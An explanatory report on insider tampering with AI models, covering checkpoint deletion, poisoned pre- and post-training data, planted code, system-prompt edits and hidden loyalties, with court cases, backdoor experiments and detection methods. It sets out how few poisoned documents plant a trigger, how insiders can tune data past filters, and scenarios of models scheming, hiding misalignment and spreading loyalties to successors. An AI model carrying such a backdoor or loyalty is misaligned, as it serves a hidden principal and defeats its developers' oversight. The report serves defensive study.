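# Kinds of Insider Tampering with AI Systems: Sabotage, Poisoned Data, Planted Code, Prompt Edits and Hidden Loyalties

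## What is insider tampering, and where in the making of a model can it happen?

Insider tampering is a secret or unauthorised change to an AI system by someone who has legitimate access to it. Unlike theft, which leaves the original unchanged, tampering leaves the company with a model that works worse than it should or serves someone else's interests. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to write, converse and produce software. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

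Security engineers sort harms to computer systems into three categories: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Someone who copies a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) breaches confidentiality. Someone who floods a data centre with traffic until it stops responding attacks availability. Integrity concerns alteration. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the US Code's definition of integrity, "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". For AI, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines a system as having integrity when it is free of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. A modification need not be both secret and unauthorised to breach integrity. A chief executive who has the authority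 to order a change to a model can still breach its integrity by hiding the change, and an engineer who wrecks a training run in full view of colleagues also breaches it.

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention. Companies already have a reason to prevent outages, because they lose revenue, and the RAND Corporation has published a framework for protecting weights against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering. The problem is also potentially harder than in ordinary software, where a reviewer can read the instructions a programmer wrote. A language model learns its behaviour from examples, so if someone slips bad examples into the training data, a reviewer can't find an offending line in the finished model. The bad examples only make its weights slightly different.

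*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), broadly defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and it includes accidental harm in the threat. For tampering with models, a narrower definition is more useful, in which an insider is anyone with authorised access to the developer's systems, from an intern to the chief executive, who alters something on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both ends of that range. Senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and pressure the people who review them. Junior researchers and engineers lack that authority, but they handle the data and the weights directly, and their actions attract less notice. A spy with a stolen password can do much of what its owner could do,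 so the distinction between insiders and intruders is less clear than it sounds.

AI systems now have similar access. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could exploit a privileged insider position if their aims diverged from the developer's. It cites Anthropic's figures that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, and that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. As machines take over more of the reviewing, a human insider's change to code or data also becomes less likely to be seen by a colleague who might ask what it is for.

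### The stages of making a model

Building a frontier model takes several stages, and at each one staff handle something they could alter. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning outlines the usual training sequence.

Making a model begins with pre-training data. Developers scrape text from the internet and filter it, and the model learns from it to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. By one estimate that NIST cites, a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Because so much of the text comes from the open web, outsiders can poison it by publishing pages, but they can't control whether those pages survive the filters. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". An employee may be able to read the filters and prepare data that passes them, or replace a filter with a worse one that lets other people's poisoned data through.

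The training code feeds batches of data to the model, measures the error (the loss) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An engineer who can edit this code can change what the model learns without touching the stored data. NIST lists control of source code, including the random number generator and third-party libraries, among the capabilities an attacker might have. Banerjee and Aarne call attacks that use bugs in training infrastructure "quite plausible" but leave them out of their analysis, even though an engineer on the inside has a great deal of access to that infrastructure.

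The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. Someone with write access to the storage could delete, corrupt or replace the checkpoints. Crude damage is detectable because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, random noise in the weights makes the loss jump, and a developer who logged the loss at every checkpoint can see the jump. In a plainer account of the same ideas, Banerjee adds that developers may have the information to detect an attack but be moving so fast that they skip the check.

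Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on a set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These datasets are much smaller than the pre-training corpus and mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning them generally takes an insider, although users can influence some of the data by giving dishonest thumbs-up ratings. They also think developers probably vet this data less rigorously than web text. Staff could alter the ideal answers, the comparisons or the reward model.

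Evaluation comes next, though careful developers also test checkpoints during training. Staff could weaken a test or falsify its result. Doing so wouldn't change the model, but it would remove a chance to catch an earlier change. Tampering with the automated monitoring of a model in use has the same effect.

To serve a model, the developer loads its finished weights onto the machines that handle users' requests. An insider could carry out a model swap here, replacing the approved weights with a version trained elsewhere. Precautions about training data would not prevent this. To detect a swap, the developer can regularly compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash of the approved weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. This check doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no stable hash to compare against.

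The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator places before every conversation. A typical one might tell the model that it is a financial assistant and should be concise. Someone with access can edit it like any other text file, and the model's behaviour can change from the next conversation on, with no retraining.

### Five kinds of tampering

Five kinds of tampering recur in discussions of these stages. An invented example of each:

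- Overt sabotage of training: an engineer with a grievance deletes the checkpoints of a long training run.
- Covert insertion of training data: a member of the post-training team adds a batch of examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears.
- Planted code: a programmer hides a function in the serving software that switches off a safety filter for one particular account.
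- Unauthorised edits to prompts or configuration: an employee adds a line to a chatbot's system prompt telling it to play down criticism of a politician.
- A hidden loyalty: a model gives sound advice to everyone, except that on decisions affecting its developer's chief executive it quietly steers users towards what suits him, because he had it trained that way.

Banerjee and Aarne instead divide tampering into two kinds. Model sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or more expensive to run. Model subversion leaves a working model that advances the attacker's interests, much as a sleeper agent does. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because developers measure performance all the time. Banerjee is a little less sure, because some attacks could hurt a model in real use without lowering its benchmark scores, and even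 if a score visibly drops, developers may not know what caused it.

They describe three grades of subversion. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party on every subject. This bias could do a lot of harm if a whole government relied on the model, but evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking political questions. The second grade is basic backdoors, where the bad behaviour stays dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger may be a phrase or something in the surroundings, such as signs that the model is working on US government software, and ordinary testing may never include it. The most serious grade is what they call sophisticated secret loyalties, which are hidden loyalties in models that scheme for the attacker in all sorts of situations and need no trigger.

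Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for anyone. That judgement soon became outdated. Later in 2026, Pistillo and colleagues described models that were getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognising when someone is evaluating them. A model would need both skills to scheme for a principal (the person, company or state that a hidden loyalty benefits), though having them doesn't mean that it serves one.

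The grades differ less in method than they seem to. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the attack itself may be technically identical. Poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might lead a more capable model to scheme.

Machine-learning researchers commonly call an attack that lowers a model's general usefulness an "availability" attack, and keep "integrity" for targeted behaviour such as backdoors. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, follows that usage, but Banerjee and Aarne put both kinds under integrity. The US Code's wording supports them because it mentions destruction, though deleting a checkpoint arguably counts as an attack on both availability and integrity. From here on, an integrity attack means any secret or unauthorised change that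 alters how a system behaves, whether it degrades the model or redirects it.

### What someone alters, and why

The five kinds do not form a single classification. Training data, code and prompts are things that a person can alter. Sabotage and loyalty are aims that a person can have. Any of the things may serve either aim, as this grid of hypothetical cases shows:

| Thing altered | Aim: damage the model | Aim: a hidden loyalty |
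|---|---|---|
| Training data | Wrong answers that make the model worse at mathematics | Examples in which the assistant favours one company |
| Code | A bug that slows training or spoils its results | A hidden function that rewards answers helpful to the principal |
| Checkpoints and weights | Deleted or corrupted copies | A finished model swapped for one trained to be loyal |
| System prompt | Instructions that make the answers useless | A concealed instruction to favour the principal |

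NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and, separately, by what the attacker must control. It lists some attacks several times because one technique can serve different goals. NIST also notes that an attacker can install a backdoor through source code as well as through data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that the word "poisoning" is too vague unless one specifies what was poisoned, because pre-training data, evaluation benchmarks and monitoring logs are very different targets.

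Hidden loyalties show most clearly why the separation matters. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, lists the system prompt, post-training and pre-training as alternative ways to create one. Banerjee and Aarne, though, define a sophisticated loyalty partly by its mechanism, since it needs no trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses a broader definition, under which a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors, users or others it affects. These loyalties vary in how wide a range of situations activates them and how far the model chooses its own actions. If a model inserts one fixed flaw into a rival's software only after receiving a password, Banerjee and Aarne class it as a basic backdoor, but under the research agenda's definition it also has a very narrow loyalty.

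The broader definition is better for comparing kinds of tampering because it doesn't specify how the loyalty got into the model. It does require intent, so it excludes a model that comes to favour someone by accident, as xAI said in July 2025 had happened with Grok 4 and Elon Musk.

So an investigator can't rule out a hidden loyalty just because the dataset is clean, since the loyalty could have come in through code or a swapped checkpoint. An investigator who does find altered data still can't tell from that alone what the alteration was for. An insider may also combine several kinds of tampering. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* sketches a scenario that involves at least three of the five. A model already carries a dormant backdoor, and an insider later places the password in the company's code or in a system prompt. Instances of the model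 that read the password pass it on to others, and together they tamper with the development of future models to make those loyal too.

### Three yardsticks

Detectability covers how long tampering goes unnoticed and what reveals it, which might be a jump in the loss, a mismatched hash, a user complaint or a deliberate audit. Tampering is easier to detect when an approved version exists, because investigators can compare a prompt or a finished set of weights with the copy the company signed off. Nobody has a reference copy of what a model should have learned from trillions of tokens, so investigators have far less to check against when someone tampers with the training data.

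How hard tampering is to reverse depends on what the developer must restore or rebuild. To undo a prompt edit, the developer restores the old text. A poisoned model may need retraining, and how much depends on whether a clean checkpoint survives from before the poisoning. NIST, writing about how to make a model forget particular records, distinguishes exact methods, which retrain from scratch or from a checkpoint, from approximate ones, which adjust the existing weights. Exact methods give stronger guarantees but require more computing. Repairing the model may also be a smaller job than repairing what it produced. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack in 2028, in which a coding model spends nine months putting subtle flaws into American software before its developer finds out. Retiring the model stops it from writing more flawed code, but the code it has already written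 is still running in banks and government agencies, and its owners have to rewrite it.

Consequence covers who suffers and how badly. A ruined training run wastes the developer's time and money. A subverted model can hurt its users, or people who have never used it, such as the customers of a bank whose software it wrote. Banerjee doubts his own opening scenario because a backdoor that fires on all American code would fire so often that testers would quite plausibly catch it before release. A backdoor that waits for an obscure string like "var_47" is easier to hide, but it harms only the codebases that contain the string. An attacker who has to leave the trigger to chance therefore faces a tradeoff between harm and concealment. An insider who can put the trigger where they want it can partly avoid that tradeoff.

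## What does overt sabotage of training look like, and how soon is it noticed?

Deleting files is the simplest way to sabotage training, and one engineer has gone to prison for it. In September 2024 he erased 89 terabytes of another team's models and training data at a technology company in Beijing. Prosecutors call it the city's first criminal case of damaging an AI model. A few months earlier, an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had interfered with the training of a model there, and colleagues reportedly saw bad results without knowing why.

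### The Beijing deletion

The Chongqing news site 华龙网 carries a detailed account of the Beijing case, *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), reprinted from the prosecution service's newspaper. It gives the prosecution's view of events, which the court accepted in full.

The reports identify the engineer only by his surname, Wang. He joined the company in January 2024 to work in a department making short dramas with AI. That summer the department moved its data from an old cluster of servers to a new one. It sent staff three notices telling them to move their files and warning that they would then no longer be allowed to use the old cluster. Wang and the rest of the staff acknowledged the notices, but his login still worked on the old cluster.

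At about 4 p.m. on 3 September, he logged in to the old cluster and couldn't find his own department's folder. He opened the folder of the department that developed AI games and tried to list its contents, but gave up when the system was slow to respond. He then used administrator rights to delete everything in the folder, with a command that didn't ask for confirmation, and left work for the day.

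The folder held all of the games department's development files, including several in-house models for generating and rendering 3D objects and the data for training them. Operations staff noticed a problem, traced it to Wang's computer and stopped the command after it had run for more than 17 hours. That means they stopped it after nine the next morning, so probably nobody noticed until people came back to work. If the command ran at an even pace, it removed about 5 terabytes an hour, and an alarm at six that evening could have saved nearly 80 of the 89 terabytes.

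The company dismissed Wang the same day. The games department stopped all development and spent nearly 20 days on recovery, getting most of the data back. 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026), a short television summary, reports that all of the company's AI research halted, but the longer account mentions only the games department's projects stopping. An accounting firm assessed the loss at about 204,000 yuan (roughly US$30,000), of which more than 160,000 was wages and more than 40,000 was computing. This covers the cost of the repair but not the value of the work the department would otherwise have done in those 20 days.

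Wang said the deletion was a mistake, and that he thought the company had abandoned the old cluster and didn't know other departments still kept data there. Prosecutors searched his phone and found messages to an outside acquaintance, Gao, for whom he had agreed to train models on the company's machines. The two were discussing changes to a model on the morning of the deletion. Wang had also mentioned someone who lost his job for using company resources in this way, and about a month after the deletion he told Gao he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for his side work.

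The messages are strong evidence that Wang was moonlighting and had a reason to want disk space. They are less direct evidence that he knew the files were still in use, although he had opened another department's folder before emptying it. Even on the prosecution's account, he wasn't trying to hurt the games team but wanted the space and didn't care what was stored there. Someone with a grudge and the same login could have deleted the same folder and might also have looked for the backups.

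On 4 March 2026 the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and ordered him to pay the company the 204,000 yuan. He appealed, and a higher court dismissed the appeal on 26 June 2026. The prosecutors had first had to establish that an unreleased model counted as a "computer information system". They argued that the hardware, software and data together formed a system that processed data automatically, and an outside specialist agreed that the training system qualified. They also persuaded the court to count the computing used in recovery as part of the loss. In December 2025 they had advised the company to tighten its controls, strengthen its backups and set up an emergency response procedure.

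### The ByteDance intern

There is much less reliable information about ByteDance. In October 2024 a message spread through groups on the Chinese app WeChat, saying that an intern had wrecked a large company's model training. ByteDance responded with a statement on 19 October. According to Jessie Wu of the technology site TechNode, the company admitted that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training that summer, and said it had dismissed the intern in August. ByteDance also told the intern's university and other companies in the industry, according to Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. It denied that the interference had affected its online business, its commercial projects or its large models.

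According to rumours, the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training) and had cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called both claims "seriously exaggerated" but didn't publish a figure of its own. In the Fortune article *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, Rogelberg (2024) traced another figure, of up to $10 million, to social media posts, although the headline presents it as fact.

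The Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported that the intern was a doctoral student frustrated with how the team allocated resources. According to this account, the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and the software to run them, to put destructive code into the team's shared models. Training reportedly became unstable, the results fell short of expectations, and the machine-learning team couldn't work out why. Some posts added that the intern sat through meetings about the problem pretending to know nothing. ByteDance's statement, as the press reported it, doesn't confirm the method, the motive or the failed investigation.

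It is also unclear how long the interference lasted. Jiemian placed it in June, and someone inside the company told Lv that it happened at the end of June. If the insider is right, between one and two months passed before the dismissal, but the company may have spent some of that time investigating after the damage had stopped. ByteDance later sued the intern. Court findings, like those in Beijing, would be better evidence of cost and duration than the rumours or a statement from a company with a reputation to protect.

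Staff in Beijing could see that something was wrong, because Wang's deletion left an empty folder and use of the cluster's GPUs fell from full capacity to zero. But if Jiemian is right, ByteDance's models kept training, only badly, and that can happen for many innocent reasons. An engineer may have set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) too high, the data may be messy, or a chip may be faulty. Often the idea behind the experiment just doesn't work. An engineer who sees disappointing results will usually suspect one of these long before suspecting a colleague.

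According to Jiemian, ByteDance's staff could see the poor performance but not its cause, which is the situation Banerjee worried about. This complicates Banerjee and Aarne's view that sabotage is relatively easy to detect. A company can spend weeks adjusting settings and cleaning data while the person responsible continues the sabotage.

### What the records of a training run can show

At every step of training, the software records the loss on the latest batch of text. Engineers plot these numbers as a loss curve, which normally falls steeply at first and then more slowly, with small wobbles because some batches are harder to predict than others. Engineers also watch the gradient norm. The gradient is the list of adjustments, one per weight, that would reduce the loss fastest, and its norm measures their overall size. A sudden jump in the loss or the gradient norm means something went wrong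 at about that step, though the cause could be almost anything.

Crude edits to the weights show up in the loss because a trained model's weights depend on one another. Suppose someone adds a small random number to every weight, with variance σ². Some of these changes happen to reduce the loss and others increase it, and to a first approximation the two cancel out. What remains comes from the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly it gets worse as the weights move further from where training put them. The expected rise is roughly

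$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature for every weight separately. Training tends to leave the weights in a place where the loss curves upwards in many directions. With billions of weights the sum can be large, so even slight noise can produce a visible jump.

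By the same formula, the rise in loss is proportional to the square of the noise, so noise one tenth as strong raises the loss by only a hundredth as much. An insider could therefore hide the edit by reducing the noise until the rise was indistinguishable from the loss's ordinary fluctuations. But noise that weak would also do very little damage to the model's average performance.

Narrow damage is harder to see, because the loss is an average over everything the model reads. Suppose one subject makes up 0.1% of the text, and damage to the weights doubles the model's loss on that subject from 2 to 4 while the loss on everything else stays at 2. The average rises from 2.000 to 2.002, which nobody would notice on a loss curve. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can catch the damage, but only if one of them covers the subject. They also take time to run, so developers run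 them only at intervals. Random noise is unlikely to produce such selective damage, so an insider would need to know much more about the model to cause it than to overwrite a file.

Saved checkpoints help staff work out when the damage happened. Staff can measure each checkpoint's loss on the same sample of text, which removes the variation between batches, and find the first checkpoint that does worse than it should. If the run saves a checkpoint every six hours, this narrows the search to a six-hour window, and staff can look up who had access to the system during it. Staff can also check whether someone has tampered with a checkpoint in storage because, unlike the weights still in training, a saved checkpoint should never change. If they record its hash when it is saved and keep the record somewhere safe, they can detect any later edit, including one too small to affect the loss.

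Staff can also repeat the stretch of training that went wrong, starting from a checkpoint saved before it. If the problem disappears, the cause was probably something that happened once, such as a hardware fault or a single edit to the weights. If it comes back at the same point, the cause is more likely to be in the data, the settings or the training code.

### Hardware faults as a baseline

Hardware faults also damage training runs by accident. Some faults produce a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A defective chip may miscalculate only under certain conditions, or only after long use, and then carry on normally. If these faults can go unnoticed when nobody is hiding them and developers have good reason to look for them, similar deliberate damage probably can too.

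Some faults come to light almost at once. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that faults could cause brief spikes in the loss and the gradient norm, or produce invalid numbers that spread through later calculations. Their lightweight detector looks for potentially harmful weight updates, and when it finds one, the software recomputes the most recent training step. This effectively limited the damage in experiments on language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In favourable cases, then, the delay is a single step. These models were far smaller than frontier models, though, and the detector may be harder to tune on a run with tens of thousands of GPUs.

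Other faults leave the loss curve looking normal. In the experiments reported in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the loss stayed similar while the weights drifted away from the values that fault-free hardware would have produced, and models trained on different machines ended up at different solutions. The drifted models weren't necessarily worse, because many different sets of weights can perform equally well. But a normal loss curve can't prove that nothing interfered with the weights.

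According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the damage may also appear only later, as a spike in the loss or a run that fails to converge, or it may stay hidden and lower the quality of the finished model. The size of the initial error is a poor guide to the harm, because some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. Accidental faults can therefore stay hidden for anything from one training step to the whole life of the model, a range too wide to give a typical delay.

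Google estimated in 2023 that, at the scale of its Gemini training, silent data corruption from faulty chips could affect a run every one to two weeks. A 90-day run would then have between about 6 and 13 such events. If they occur independently, chance alone would make the count vary by around three from one run to the next. One malicious disturbance would not stand out from that variation, and an engineer could reasonably blame it on a faulty chip. Larger runs use more chips for longer, so an insider's sabotage would be hidden among even more accidental faults.

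Unlike a faulty chip, a saboteur can learn which measurements colleagues watch and choose damage that doesn't show up in them. But a saboteur also has to log in, run commands or change files, which may leave records.

Defences against faulty chips also don't always work against sabotage. For example, *TrainSDC* describes running a calculation twice and comparing the answers, which can expose a chip that makes mistakes. But if an insider has altered the code or data that both calculations use, both will give the same wrong answer and the comparison won't reveal the tampering.

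### What a lost stretch of training costs

The cost of returning to an earlier checkpoint is mostly a matter of how long the damage went unnoticed. Suppose that a developer trains a model on 20,000 GPUs and values each hour of a GPU's time at $2.50. Staff discover damage and have to go back to a checkpoint from three days earlier. These figures are assumptions chosen for the example, and real prices vary with the chip and the contract. The lost work is

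20,000 GPUs × 72 hours × $2.50 = $3.6 million.

If the GPUs also sit idle for a day while staff look for the cause, the total rises by $1.2 million to $4.8 million. This excludes salaries and any cost to the company of releasing its model four days late.

Each hour of delay costs $50,000 on these assumptions. Damage that went unnoticed for 17 hours, as the deletion in Beijing did, would waste $850,000 of computing. Quiet degradation that ruined a month of training before anyone recognised it would waste $36 million. Destroying every checkpoint on the last day of a 90-day run would waste $108 million. An overt attack can therefore cost more than a quiet one, but backups that the saboteur can't reach would prevent most of that loss. Backups help much less after a month of quiet degradation, because that month's checkpoints are bad as well.

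The same price gives a rough check on the ByteDance rumours. At $2.50 an hour each, 8,000 GPUs cost $480,000 a day, so a $10 million loss would equal about three weeks of work from all of them. A loss of $20 million, the least that "tens of millions" could mean, would equal about six weeks. The month or two between the reported incident and the dismissal is long enough for the first loss and possibly the second. But either would require the intern to have ruined nearly everything those GPUs did for weeks, and ByteDance disputes both the number of GPUs and the size of the loss.

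These calculations all hold only if staff know which checkpoint came before the damage, which is much harder to establish after covert tampering than after a deletion.

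## How can added training data change a model without anyone noticing?

A few hundred extra examples can teach a model to misbehave in one rare situation without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The loss curve stays smooth, benchmark scores don't drop and no files are missing, so staff have no obvious reason to investigate.

### How a model learns an exception

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small open model (trained it further on a narrow task) to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, they put a short, meaningless phrase at the front and changed the answer to agree with the user. The resulting model replies Lima when a user guesses Quito, unless the phrase comes first, in which case it replies Quito.

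A backdoored model's attack success rate is how often it does what the attacker wanted when a prompt contains the trigger. In a working backdoor, this is close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model gets right. In this case it stayed at about 88%, the same as it would have been without the backdoor. An evaluator would have to guess the trigger phrase to find the backdoor by testing.

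A model can learn the poisoned behaviour without losing accuracy on ordinary examples by treating the trigger phrase as a cue, much as it treats a question in French as a cue to answer in French. Like narrow damage to the weights, a small number of poisoned examples barely affects the average loss. Ordinary examples don't contain the phrase, so training on them doesn't directly penalise the model's response to it, and adding more of them does little to remove the behaviour.

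Both the cue and the response can be almost anything. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One backdoor made a model refuse harmless requests, and another produced dangerous advice only when the prompt named a certain country.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

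Earlier research on poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. On that assumption, large models look safer because they are trained on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

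They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal", after a study of how best to divide a computing budget between model size and the amount of data. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

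Each poisoned document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. This behavior has little practical use, but they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

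The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is. They compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable as the 600-million-parameter one, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

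The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so as a fraction of the largest model's training data they came to

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{13\ \text{billion} \times 20} = \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model the same documents were 0.0035% of the data. If the attacker had needed that percentage at 13 billion parameters too, it would have taken about 5,400 documents. At 0.1%, a figure that earlier experiments used, it would have taken about 155,000.

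Because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, collecting more data doesn't protect the developer, and it makes the poison harder to find. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. A backdoored version scored within one percentage point of the original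 on eight standard benchmarks.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the backdoor planted with 250 documents produced only gibberish, and that the result doesn't prove the same number could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. A later experiment suggests that more complex behavior takes much more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to give a model with 4 billion parameters a backdoor that affects its actions as an agent. It counted the trigger as working on a prompt if it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. Even by that generous count, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of post-training, whether the data included 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, ten times as much as the 50,000 documents, the figure was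 20%. Each setting was run only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but 250 documents would have been far too few.

Souly and colleagues' pre-training backdoors also did not survive later fine-tuning in their tests. It seems fairly certain that the number of documents needed to teach a given simple behaviour barely grows with the size of the model. It is much less clear how many documents an attacker would need for a behaviour they would actually want.

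### Who can reach the data

Outsiders can supply enough text to poison pre-training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. That is more than 1,600 times the poisoned fraction of their largest model's training data. The difficulty for outsiders is getting the text past the developer's filters.

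Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a hypothetical model that has 5 trillion parameters and reads 100 trillion tokens. They suppose that the developer's filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If the filter removes a fraction r of what the attacker publishes, and n documents have to get through, the attacker must publish

$$N = \frac{n}{1-r} = \frac{250}{1-0.999} = 250{,}000$$

documents. Using a somewhat shorter average document than Souly and colleagues report, Banerjee and Aarne put this at 287 million tokens, still only 0.00029% of the training data. The calculation stretches the 250-document result to a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment. It also ignores false alarms, which get expensive at this scale. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of good text would throw away a trillion tokens.

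An insider who can run the filter in private may not need the other 249,750 documents, because they can revise each document until it passes and then check whether the final dataset includes it. An outsider gets no such feedback and may have to wait until the model is finished to find out whether anything worked.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest dividing the work on filters so that few people understand the whole system. They accept that this slows everyone down and concentrates knowledge in those few. They also suggest canary tests, in which staff plant known bad samples and check that the filters remove them. These tests could expose a filter that someone had disabled or replaced, but they wouldn't catch data written to get past a working filter.

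Post-training data mostly comes from inside the company or its suppliers, and poisoning it again takes only a small amount of data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the amount of harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They note that companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have done less work on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison web data. A contractor's employee can be an insider even without working at the developer's offices.

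An insider could also tamper with the comparisons between answers used in post-training, which would be harder to notice. They could change which answer is marked as better without writing any new text, or they may only need to select which comparisons to keep. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, test a way of selecting from an existing set of comparisons, called logit-linear selection. The researchers instruct a model to hold some bias and score each pair by how much the instruction shifts the model towards the answer that people preferred. They then train another model on the highest-scoring pairs, and in some settings that model picks up the bias. The remaining text and labels are all genuine, and the tampering consists only of choosing which pairs to leave out, so an audit that looked for added or edited examples would find none.

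Post-training datasets are small enough to read, which helps the defender. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one, but still has to recognise it as poisoned.

### Data that doesn't look like what it teaches

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As Feng and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. When asked about animals afterwards, the student often names the owl, and it may also bring up owls when answering everyday questions. Other researchers have since transferred misaligned behaviour in a similar way, according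 to *Subliminal Steering* (2026).

Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, summarise, depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change d, which carries the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

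$$d^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J d) = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step and a teacher whose weights have changed. In the number experiments, the teachers usually have an instruction in their prompt instead of changed weights, so the argument is at best a partial explanation, and researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

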